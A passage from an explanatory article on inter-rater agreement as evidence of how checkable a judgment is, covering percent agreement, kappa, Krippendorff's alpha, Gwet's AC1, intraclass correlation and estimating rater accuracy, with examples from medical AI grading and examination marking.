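# Agreement between raters as evidence of how checkable a judgment is

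## What does agreement between raters measure?

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same thing independently reach the same verdict. Researchers measure it in medicine, education, law, scientific publishing and AI development, mostly where someone's judgment is the only way to decide whether an answer is good. In a case from medical AI, two physicians read the same exchange between a user and a chatbot, and each decides independently whether the chatbot's answer meets a stated criterion, such as one about referring emergencies. One physician marks the criterion as met, the other marks it as not met, and there is no answer key to settle the disagreement.

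Such splits are common. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts of this kind by 186 physicians, all from HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating AI answers to health questions. The physicians split in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. The median case had two graders, so a split usually means one against one. Careless grading, vague criteria, or answers on which good physicians will always differ could each produce such a figure, so on its own it doesn't measure how far anyone can check a medical answer.

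### The basic terms

A rater is a person or AI model that makes judgments. Raters include paid data annotators, clinicians, peer reviewers, court judges, and AI models that grade the output of other models. An item is one thing that a rater judges. In HealthBench, an item is one combination of conversation, response and criterion, so a chatbot response judged on several criteria counts as several items.

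Agreement between raters compares different people's judgments of the same item, while self-agreement compares one person's judgments of the same item at two different times. Researchers measure self-agreement far less often. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a search of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, which found only 56 that reported it. One of the ten researchers interviewed for the paper doubted that anyone had ever measured it.

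Ground truth is the correct answer, if there is one, regardless of what the raters say. Harvey and colleagues describe it as the true value of the concept that a label is meant to capture. They warn that this value may be unknown or contested, and that a single true value may not exist. In practice, research teams often substitute "gold labels", which usually come from an expert and are still opinions, though they may be very good ones.

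An output is checkable to the extent that a procedure other than someone's unaided opinion can show that it is right or wrong. A check can be partial. In an example from Harvey and colleagues, an annotator has labelled a photograph of a tree as a strawberry, and anyone can establish that the label is wrong without knowing the tree's species.

In measurement theory, reliability is how reproducible ratings are, and validity is whether they measure what they are meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The thermometer is reliable because it gives the same reading every time, but it is inaccurate. Two thermometers with the same fault would agree perfectly, so comparing raters gives direct evidence about reliability but only indirect evidence about validity.

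### A proof, a diagnosis and an essay

How much agreement matters depends on what else can settle the question. For example, a mathematical proof can be written in the formal language of a proof assistant, a program that checks each step against fixed rules of inference. *Borrowed Judgment*, a chapter of an online book about verification, explains that in such systems, which go back to AUTOMATH in 1970, a person supplies the idea behind the proof and the machine checks every step. If two mathematicians disagree about whether the proof is sound, they can settle the dispute by running the program, and polling other mathematicians would add nothing. Somebody must still judge whether the formal statement captures the theorem that people had in mind.

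A diagnosis often can't be checked until long after it is made. Suppose two physicians look at the same scan, and one suspects a tumour where the other sees a harmless scar. A correct answer already exists, but neither physician has access to it. Over the following months the patch may grow or stay as it is, but treatment can change what would have happened, and some patients never come back. Checks can also be very slow. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population.

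Suppose two readers compare two essays and prefer different ones. No program or later event will settle which essay is better. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) leaves artistic and creative tasks out of its account of how to verify language models' answers because evaluating such tasks depends largely on social norms or personal sentiment.

Anyone can still check some things about an essay, such as its word count or its dates. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place tasks on a scale from observable to subjective. At the observable end, a rater counts how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document. Guidelines can define the tasks in the middle well, but these still leave room for reasonable disagreement, such as over what an unclear image shows. At the subjective end, a rater must draw on personal background and belief, as when deciding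 whether a remark is sexist. One essay can raise questions from across this scale.

An agreement rate alone does not distinguish the proof, the scan and the essay. Suppose two raters give the same verdict on 78 of 100 items in each case. For the proofs, the program can identify which mathematician was wrong on each of the 22 disputed items, and it may also find errors among the 78 they agreed on. For the scans, one physician was also wrong in each dispute, but it may take months to learn which. For the essays, perhaps neither rater made a mistake.

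### Why agreement stands in for a check

People measure agreement rather than accuracy because measuring accuracy requires ground truth. As Harvey and colleagues observe, a team that already had the ground truth for every item would not need raters. Agreement requires only that at least two people label the same items, and it is easy to calculate, though the formulas differ in how they treat matches that occur by chance (see the next section). Seven of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed calculated agreement. Some added that they needed a high figure for outsiders to accept their data, even though they knew that high agreement does not imply correct labels.

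In theory, too, if a procedure settles the answer to a question, competent people who apply it should agree. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn went further and treated agreement as a necessary condition of expertise. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) states the more modest version on which most annotation projects rely. A project's guidelines are supposed to define a correct label for each item, but there is no reference copy to check the labels against, so researchers test whether the process is reproducible. A process that gives different results each time cannot be correct every time, so reliability is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Researchers test with different people because one person tested twice might remember the earlier answers.

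The argument holds only under the conditions Artstein lists. The raters must follow written guidelines and work independently. They should come from a well-defined population, so that researchers know what assumptions they shared before reading the guidelines, and the sample of items must be representative. Independence is perhaps the easiest condition to violate. Two raters who discuss the hard cases will agree more often, but the increase is not evidence that a third person with the same guidelines would agree with them.

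The economist Robin Hanson raises a related worry in *What Info Is Verifiable?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. When many people answer the same question, their best strategy may be to report the truth, particularly if coordinating on any other answer is too hard. But people sometimes coordinate on the answer that somebody wants to hear, or punish those who contradict it. A totalitarian regime might insist that everyone agree that it is fair and kind, and that these facts are plain and verifiable.

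### The inference in both directions

People infer from agreement between raters that a matter is checkable, and from disagreement that it is not. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives a cautious version of both inferences, in which high agreement indicates clear instructions and straightforward data, while low agreement may reveal an ambiguous task, several valid interpretations or inconsistent raters. Wei's essay gives a bolder version, in which the first property that makes a task verifiable is objective truth, glossed as "everyone agrees what good solutions are". Taken literally, this makes consensus the definition of truth, though it may only be shorthand in a short essay.

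Neither conclusion follows from the argument that competent people applying a settled procedure will agree. People can also agree for other reasons, such as common training or a common prejudice. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), give the example of two observers of the same event who share a prejudice and may both be wrong. Low agreement does not prove that there is no good procedure, because the raters may lack competence or may not understand which procedure to apply.

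In one case from research on television violence, agreement between raters proved little. Kraus and Kroll recount how a group at UCLA classified programmes by category of violence and worked hard to get their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The labels were checkable in the sense that anyone could compare them with the scheme's rules, but few viewers would have recognised the result as a description of violence.

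*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) provides a smaller example. Trainee linguists decided which pieces of text express an evaluation, and they agreed with one another more on texts about entertainment than on texts from any other field. Yet on those same texts, their agreement with the senior researcher whose labels served as the gold standard was among the lowest. This suggests that the trainees shared some mistakes, but it doesn't prove it, because the gold standard was one expert's judgment and the trainees' reading may have been defensible.

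Raters can also disagree about work that is easy to check, such as school mathematics. Meadows and Billington, in a review of research on examination marking, describe experiments of 1912 and 1913 in which Starch and Elliott had many teachers mark the same script. The marks for an English script varied widely. Starch and Elliott expected more consistency in mathematics but found that the marks varied even more. They suggested that some teachers had taken the script's poor appearance into account while others had ignored it. If so, the teachers could have agreed about every line of the mathematics and still given different marks because they disagreed about what the mark should cover.

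Markers of mathematics can agree much more closely. The College Entrance Examination Board, which set entrance papers for American colleges, had 413 algebra papers and 396 geometry papers from June 1921 marked twice by readers working independently. According to a letter in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Letters to the Editor*, the two sets of marks correlated at .986 for algebra and .956 for geometry, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier experiments, because a high correlation is easier to obtain across hundreds of scripts of varying quality than on a single script, and a correlation does not show whether one reader was uniformly harsher than another. Even so, the Board's results make it hard to maintain that the scatter of marks in 1913 came from something uncheckable in mathematics.

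### Three explanations of low agreement

Low agreement can arise in at least three ways. Rater noise is disagreement caused by slips, inattention, lack of skill or variation from one occasion to the next, as when a tired physician overlooks the sentence in which the chatbot told the user to call an ambulance. Underspecification is disagreement that arises because the question or the case leaves out information or allows several readings. For example, if the user never mentioned her age, one physician may picture a student and another a pensioner. Missing ground truth is disagreement that would remain among careful, informed raters who read the question the same way, because no single answer is correct. For instance, two attentive editors might disagree about whether a plain essay is better than an ornate one.

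Harvey and colleagues use finer categories. Their category of error corresponds to rater noise. They split underspecification into ambiguity, where the instructions give too little detail, and impossibility, where the item contains too little information. Subjectivity covers labels that depend on a rater's values or beliefs, which are the labels most likely to lack a ground truth. They also add a problem of identity, which an agreement rate may not reveal. If a project is meant to find out what people prefer and an AI model supplies the labels, the labels are the wrong ones even when they match what people would have said.

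These distinctions matter in practice because retraining raters does not fix a badly worded question. Harvey and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and others in which managers treated every low-agreement label as a rater's error. The managers rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them, although disagreement on that scale more likely meant the task was ambiguous or impossible.

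The subject matter is not a safe guide to why raters disagree, either. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagree in stable and individually coherent ways about whether one sentence follows from another, even though the task looks objective, as *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) recounts. Slips alone would not produce that stability. In the HealthBench medical data, by contrast, Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of a split between physicians by about 2.5, while genuine medical ambiguity did not change the odds. Missing context and ambiguous phrasing accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained. Separating the causes requires more than an agreement rate, and a later section describes methods for doing so.

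This question now matters in practice for AI developers because they train and grade models on human judgments wherever no automatic check exists. A program can test code against a set of cases or compare a mathematical answer with a key. But for creative writing, safety and open-ended reasoning, Stanford AIMS Lab notes that human annotators or AI judges assess the output, and that they disagree. A developer who takes this disagreement as proof that no right answer exists may abandon a task that only needed a clearer question. Developers may also train a model to repeat a mistake that all the raters share if they take agreement as proof of correctness.

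## How is agreement calculated, and why do the measures differ?

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which raters give the same answer. Most other measures correct for the matches that would occur by chance, and they differ because statisticians disagree about how to define chance agreement. On some data, the same ratings look nearly perfect under one formula and nearly random under another.

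Suppose raters A and B answer yes or no to every item in two sets of 100 items, and they agree on 85 in each set.

| Set | Both yes | Both no | A yes, B no | A no, B yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 43 | 42 | 8 | 7 |
| Skewed | 84 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

### Percent agreement

For two raters, percent agreement is

$$p_a = \frac{m}{n}$$

where $m$ is the number of items on which they give the same answer and $n$ is the number of items. With more than two raters, researchers usually count agreeing pairs. In the notation used here, the formula in *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) is

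$$p_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{r_{ij}(r_{ij}-1)}{r(r-1)}$$

where $r$ is the number of raters, $k$ is the number of possible answers, and $r_{ij}$ is the number of raters who gave item $i$ the answer $j$. If two of three raters say yes and the third says no, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the item contributes one third.

Percent agreement works for any data in categories and is easy to understand, but it rises when one answer is much more common than the others. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, calculate that two raters who answer independently will agree on 50% of items if both say yes half the time, and on 82% if both say yes 90% of the time. Two raters who each say yes to 90% of the items must agree on at least 80%, even if they never say no to the same one.

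### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, and it became the standard one. Xie (2013) cites a count of more than 3,300 articles that referred to Cohen's paper between 1994 and 2009. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of items to which A and B say yes, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's idea of chance is that the two raters' answers have nothing to do with each other, but each rater still says yes as often as before. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

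In the balanced set, A says yes 51 times and B says yes 50 times. By chance they would both say yes on 0.51 × 0.50 = 0.255 of the items and both say no on 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.245, so $p_e$ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

In the skewed set, A says yes 92 times and B says yes 91 times. The agreement expected by chance is 0.92 × 0.91 = 0.8372 for yes and 0.08 × 0.09 = 0.0072 for no, so $p_e$ is 0.8444. The raters agree on 85 of the 100 items, about half an item more than expected by chance, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.8444)/(1 − 0.8444), or about 0.04.

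Researchers often call this drop the kappa paradox, and it occurs in real data. A 2026 study of reviews at Nature-family journals found 84.7% agreement but a kappa of 0.12. Kappa is also sensitive to small changes in skewed data. If both raters had said no to one of the 84 items to which they both said yes, kappa would have been 0.13 rather than 0.04. The same change in the balanced set leaves kappa at 0.70.

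Kappa also works with more than two categories. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of a handbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, reports how two methods sorted 223 psychiatric patients into four diagnoses. The methods agree on 58.7% of patients and would agree on 27% by chance, so kappa is 0.43. That is far higher than the kappa for the raters who agreed on 85% of the skewed set.

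For ordered categories, such as a scale from 1 to 5, a weighted version of kappa gives partial credit when two ratings are close but not identical. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), which scores AI models for geographic data on several scales, reports a weighted kappa of 0.912 for ease of access. The unweighted kappa was lower because it counts all disagreements equally, even though the raters never differed by more than one level.

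### Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's formula uses a separate rate of saying yes for each of two raters. An earlier coefficient, William Scott's pi, averages the two rates, $\pi = (p_A + p_B)/2$, and sets chance agreement at $\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2$. Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's approach to several raters. It uses the pairwise version of $p_a$ given above, and its chance term is the sum of the squared shares of each answer. For the two invented sets it gives 0.70 and 0.04, almost the same as Cohen's kappa.

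Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. For two raters and yes-no answers, $D_o$ is simply the share of disputed items, 0.15 in both sets. The expected disagreement is

$$D_e = \frac{2 n_1 n_0}{N(N-1)}$$

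where $n_1$ is the number of yes ratings, $n_0$ the number of no ratings and $N$ the total. The skewed set has 183 yes ratings and 17 no ratings, so $D_e$ is 2 × 183 × 17/(200 × 199) = 0.1563 and alpha is about 0.04. In the balanced set, with 101 and 99, $D_e$ is 0.5025 and alpha is 0.70.

The formula for alpha makes it close to Fleiss's kappa. In *Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients*, Moss (2023) shows that alpha equals $\kappa + (1 - \kappa)/N$, where $\kappa$ is Fleiss's kappa and $N$ is the total number of ratings, so the difference soon becomes negligible as $N$ grows.

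People choose alpha mainly because it is flexible. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, though an item counts only if at least two people rated it. It also works with numerical ratings if the analyst replaces "same or different" with the squared difference between two ratings, as *krippendorffsalpha*, an article on the software package of that name, explains. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, presents alpha as a general test of how far data can be trusted to represent something worth analysing.

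That flexibility doesn't protect alpha from skew. In *RedactionBench* (2026), raters judged which parts of a text to redact. They nearly always redacted some kinds of passage and nearly always left others alone. When the researchers calculated alpha separately for each kind, it fell even where raw agreement was high. They kept those figures only to demonstrate the failure, and used another measure.

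### Gwet's AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, offered AC1 as a remedy for the paradox. The outer formula is the same as kappa's, with a different chance term:

$$AC1 = \frac{p_a - p_g}{1 - p_g}, \qquad p_g = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j(1-\pi_j)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the share of all ratings that give the answer $j$. For yes-no questions the chance term reduces to $p_g = 2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the pooled share of yes ratings. AC1 suits unordered categories and any number of raters, and a weighted version, AC2, handles ordered or numerical ratings.

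Gwet assumed that raters are certain about some items and flip a fair coin on the rest. Chance agreement is then the probability that at least one rater is guessing and the two still match. A guess produces a match half the time, so chance agreement is half the probability of guessing. Because nobody can observe who guessed, Gwet estimated that probability from the spread of the answers, as $4\pi(1-\pi)$, reasoning that an even mix of yes and no may be a sign of guessing.

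In the skewed set, $\pi$ is 0.915, so the estimated probability of guessing is 0.31 and $p_g$ is 0.156. AC1 is (0.85 − 0.156)/(1 − 0.156) = 0.82. In the balanced set, the estimated probability of guessing is almost exactly 1, $p_g$ is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.70. That estimate is hard to take literally, because the raters agreed on 85 items and would have agreed on only about 50 if at least one rater had been guessing on every item.

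### Which correction is right?

The Brennan-Prediger coefficient makes the simplest assumption, that a guesser is equally likely to pick any of the $k$ answers, so its chance term is $1/k$, or 0.5 for yes-no questions.

| Measure | Data it suits | Meaning of chance | Balanced | Skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories, two or more raters | No correction | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, two raters | Unrelated answers, each rater's own rates | 0.70 | 0.04 |
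| Fleiss's kappa | Categories, several raters | Unrelated answers, pooled rates | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or numbers; gaps allowed | Ratings drawn at random from the whole set | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Categories, two or more raters | Coin flips on some items | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Brennan–Prediger | Categories, two or more raters | Every answer equally likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |

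The objection to kappa is that raters don't guess on every item. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* points out that multiplying the raters' yes rates gives a probability of agreement only if their ratings are independent, and the ratings of two people who read the same items carefully are not. Kappa can also give results that look absurd. In the study of geographic models, it was 0.00 for an attribute on which raters agreed on 13 of 14 models. This follows from the formula, because if one rater gives every item the same score, chance agreement equals observed agreement however often the two raters match. The study also reports 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed on all 14 models, although with complete agreement kappa is either 1 or undefined.

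Vach and Gerke argue against AC1 because $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is the probability that two independent raters with the same yes rate *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For a given percent agreement, it rises as the data become more skewed, even though skew makes agreement by luck more likely. It can come close to 1 for raters whose answers are unrelated. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and never say no to the same one, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

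Artstein illustrates the same point with a larger example. In a text of more than 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 belong to passages that rename a gene. If two annotators each marked 200 words and symbols, with no overlap, they would still agree on 98% of the text. AC1 would also be about 0.98, while kappa would be just below zero. Kappa would be a much better guide for anyone who wanted a list of gene renamings.

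AC1 has a practical advantage. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. But if AC1 measures something different from kappa, as Vach and Gerke argue, its stability isn't evidence that it better estimates what kappa measures.

Moss addresses the dispute with a model of how ratings arise. For each item, a rater either knows the true answer or guesses. If two raters know the answer with fixed probabilities $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability that they agree because both know it is $s_1 s_2$, which Moss calls the knowledge coefficient. Familiar formulas give this quantity under different assumptions about the guesses. The Brennan–Prediger formula is correct if all raters guess evenly among the answers, and Cohen's and Fleiss's kappas are correct if they all guess each answer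 as often as it is true. AC1 comes from a similar model, but it does not equal the knowledge coefficient.

In Moss's simulations of raters who broke these assumptions to varying degrees, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient was usually the closest to the true value. It was off by less than 0.04 on average in every setting, while kappa was off by more than 0.3 in the worst ones. An old objection is that researchers could inflate the coefficient by adding answers nobody uses. An unused "unsure" option would raise it from 0.70 to 0.78 in both invented sets. Gwet dismisses this as malpractice, but a questionnaire can also contain a useless option by accident. Moss recommends reporting Cohen's or Fleiss's kappa alongside Brennan–Prediger.

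The model also shows why no formula can determine from the counts alone whether raters in the skewed case are judging the items. Suppose the raters never look at the items and just say yes about 92% of the time. They would produce roughly 84 joint yeses, 1 joint no and 15 splits. Now suppose that yes is the correct answer to all 100 items, and that each rater independently knows this 83% of the time and otherwise flips a coin. They would produce practically the same table. Kappa's value near zero fits the first explanation, and Brennan–Prediger's 0.70 fits the second. A researcher could distinguish between them by adding items whose correct answer is known to be no, but that requires some ground truth.

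Moss's framework also requires each item to have one true answer. He accepts that psychiatric diagnoses meet this requirement but excludes film reviews. "Known or guessed" may not describe how raters decide a question such as which of two essays is better.

### Numerical ratings and the intraclass correlation

For scores on a numerical scale, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation, or ICC. Gwet (2021), in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, draws the line in the same place, with chance-corrected coefficients for categories and the ICC for quantities. In its basic form it is

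$$ICC = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the items' true scores, meaning how much the items really differ, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the raters' errors. Versions of the ICC differ in what they count as error. The absolute-agreement version penalises a rater who is always one point harsher than the others, and the consistency version does not. Some studies also report the ICC for the average of several ratings, which is normally higher than for a single one because errors partly cancel out.

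The ICC has no term for chance, but it depends heavily on which items the raters saw. Suppose the error variance is 1. If the true variance is 4, the ICC is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. If the same raters score a more uniform batch with a true variance of 1, the ICC falls to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50, even though their scores for the same item differ by just as much as before. Skew affects kappa for a related reason, since yes-no answers vary little when nearly all of them are yes.

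In a small study, *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models to plan and analyse a search for genes that predict how lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Each model produced some outputs with a package of research skills from the researchers' employer and some without it. Two experts, who did not know which model had produced each output, scored the 21 outputs for overall quality on a seven-point scale. The ICC for a single rating was −0.15.

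Researchers estimate how much the items differ by taking the variation between the items' average scores and subtracting the part that rater error would produce. When the items are similar and the sample is small, this estimate of the variance can fall below zero, even though a true variance can't. The outputs here seem to have been similar, with mean scores of 5.11 without the package and 5.50 with it.

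The two experts' scores differed by an average of only 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, but the ICC was −0.15. With the same gap, the ICC could have been high if the outputs had ranged from useless to excellent. The gap was still larger than the 0.39-point advantage the study found for the package, so the ratings were too noisy to confirm that advantage. Yao and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the low ICC, including poor calibration of the experts, real ambiguity in the task and the small differences between outputs. Because it comes from only 21 outputs, the ICC is weak evidence that the quality of a research plan can't be judged.

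### Where "fair" and "substantial" come from

Many papers translate their coefficient into words, usually with a scale from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the scale's labels for kappa values as follows.

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
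| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch offered their scale as a guideline and acknowledged that its divisions were arbitrary. Nothing changes in the raters' behaviour between 0.60 and 0.61. The scale also doesn't account for what the ratings are used for. A level of agreement that is adequate for sorting holiday photographs may be dangerous when choosing patients for surgery.

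Applying the labels to other coefficients causes more problems. In the skewed set, agreement would be "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Vach and Gerke object to using the labels for AC1 because it is nearly always higher than kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also advises against it.

### Confidence intervals and small panels

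A different sample of items would give a somewhat different coefficient, so each coefficient needs a confidence interval, a range that shows how precise it is. For the balanced set, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for kappa of about 0.56 to 0.84, which covers values from "moderate" to "almost perfect". For the skewed set, the interval is about −0.19 to 0.26. Real studies are often no more precise. Moss reanalysed a study in which four judges sorted 50 breast cancer biopsies into five categories, and found a kappa of 0.57 with an interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

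These intervals account for random variation in which items are chosen, but not for a mistaken model of chance agreement. In one of Moss's simulations, where the true answers were distributed very differently from the raters' guesses, nominal 95% intervals around Cohen's kappa contained the knowledge coefficient only 37% of the time with 20 items. With 100 items, they contained it only 9% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

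Measured agreement also depends on which raters happen to be chosen. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, noted that existing variance formulas accounted for the sampling of items but not the sampling of raters. If a study has only two raters, and they trained together or one is unusually strict, rating another thousand items will measure their agreement more precisely but won't show how well a different pair would agree. Adding a third rater makes three pairs, but the pairs overlap, so one eccentric rater affects two of them.

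Two ratings per item are less of a problem when many people supply them. The HealthBench verdicts came from 186 physicians, so the overall rate of disagreement does not depend on one pair's habits. In the lung cancer study, the same two experts scored all 21 outputs, so a third expert might have changed the result considerably.

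## What does an agreement rate imply about accuracy?

We can estimate accuracy from an agreement rate if we assume that every item has a right answer and that raters make mistakes independently. The estimate is only as good as those assumptions, but it gives a sense of how much error a given amount of disagreement would represent if they held.

### Two raters and a yes-no question

Suppose two raters each give the right answer with probability $p$. On a yes-no question they agree when both are right, with probability $p^2$. They also agree when both are wrong, with probability $(1-p)^2$, because there is only one wrong answer to give. Their agreement rate is therefore

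$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

| Agreement | Accuracy if both are usually right | Accuracy if both are usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| 73% | 83.9% | 16.1% |
| 81% | 89.4% | 10.6% |

Each rater is right more often than the two agree, because a mistake by either one can make them disagree. The physicians in the HealthBench data disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If each case had exactly two graders and a right answer, the formula would give an accuracy of about 87% for each grader.

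The last column is there because the equation has two solutions. Two raters who both confused the "yes" and "no" buttons would agree just as often as two who hadn't. Researchers usually have other evidence to rule this out, such as a few items with known answers, but they can't rule it out from the agreement rate alone.

The formula also assumes that the two raters are equally accurate. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

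$$2a-1 = (2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

If two raters agree 73% of the time, each might be right 84% of the time, or one might always be right and the other right only 73% of the time. Assuming that a senior clinician is always right overstates junior students' error rates if the senior clinician also makes mistakes. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes this assumption as tempting, at least when the senior clinician is compared with junior students.

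The formula also assumes, less obviously, that raters are equally accurate on items whose correct answer is yes and items whose correct answer is no. The raters in the previous section who say yes about 92% of the time without looking at the items agree on about 85% of them, so the formula gives an accuracy of 92%. But if the correct answer to half the items is no, they are right only half the time.

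A milder case produces a smaller error in the same direction. Suppose half the answers are yes and half are no, and that both raters always recognise a no but miss 30% of the yeses. Each rater is 85% accurate. They agree on 58% of the yes items and all of the no items, or 79% overall, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 88%. The raters' errors are independent among items with the same right answer, but not over the whole set, because all the errors fall on the yes items. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises an earlier paper for confusing these two kinds of independence and so getting the error rates wrong.

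Uebersax (1989), in *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, describes accuracy estimates based on agreement as either direct estimates or upper bounds, depending on how the ratings are produced. Raters' answers are most plausibly independent, given the right answer, when the raters have separate sources of information. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) gives the example of advisers who did not communicate. Experts with the same training may make the same mistakes, as a later section discusses.

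### The square-root ceiling for numerical ratings

For numerical ratings, let $T$ be the average score that a very large panel of similar raters would give an item, and let $E$ be one rater's departure from it. That rater's score is $X = T + E$. If $E$ is unrelated to $T$, the covariance of $X$ and $T$ is just the variance of $T$, so their correlation is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}} = \sqrt{ICC}$$

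If the large panel's average is the truth, a rater's correlation with the truth is the square root of the reliability, $\sqrt{ICC}$. If the average departs from the truth, the rater's correlation with the truth is $\sqrt{ICC}$ multiplied by the panel's own correlation with the truth, assuming that individual errors are also unrelated to the truth. The panel's correlation is at most 1, so $\sqrt{ICC}$ is a ceiling. For an ICC of 0.50, the ceiling is 0.71. It is higher than the ICC because the errors of both raters lower their correlation with each other, but only one rater's errors lower that rater's correlation with the truth. Accuracy was higher than agreement in the yes-no case for the same reason.

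High agreement allows for high accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of position bias in AI judges, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Reliability analysis doesn't detect this bias when the judges share it, because their scores still agree. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant error, such as that of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

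### How much does averaging help?

If one rater is too noisy, researchers can average several. With $k$ raters whose errors are independent and equally large, the variance of $T$ stays the same and the error variance falls to $\sigma_E^2/k$. Putting that into the formula for the ICC gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$ICC_k = \frac{k \times ICC}{1+(k-1) \times ICC}$$

One group of psychiatrists, discussed in a later section, had a single-rater ICC of 0.269. The average of three such raters has a reliability of 3 × 0.269/(1 + 2 × 0.269), or about 0.52, and reaching 0.80 takes about eleven raters.

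| Raters averaged | Reliability | Highest possible correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The calculation assumes that raters' scores vary around one common value. If they don't, averaging more scores still makes the result more reproducible, but it may not make it more accurate. Suppose half of all diners love very hot food and the other half can't bear it. A large panel's average score for a very hot curry will be near the middle of the scale, and a second large panel will produce nearly the same average. Hardly any diner would give the curry that score, and averaging more scores won't show how good it is.

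Majority voting combines yes-no answers the way averaging combines scores. If three raters are each right 84% of the time and err independently, at least two of them are right on 93% of items. If each is right only 16% of the time, which would produce the same agreement rate, the majority is right on 7%.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one equal weight. With enough overlapping labels, we can do better by estimating how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. Dawid and Skene showed how to do this even when nobody knows the right answers, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Because the estimates of the answers and of the raters' error rates depend on each other, their method starts with a guess at the answers and improves both sets of estimates in turn.

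Walter and Irwig illustrate the underlying model with chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three readers independently looked for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. All three said no for 1,513 men and yes for 34. Only one reader said yes for 103 men, and exactly two said yes for 42.

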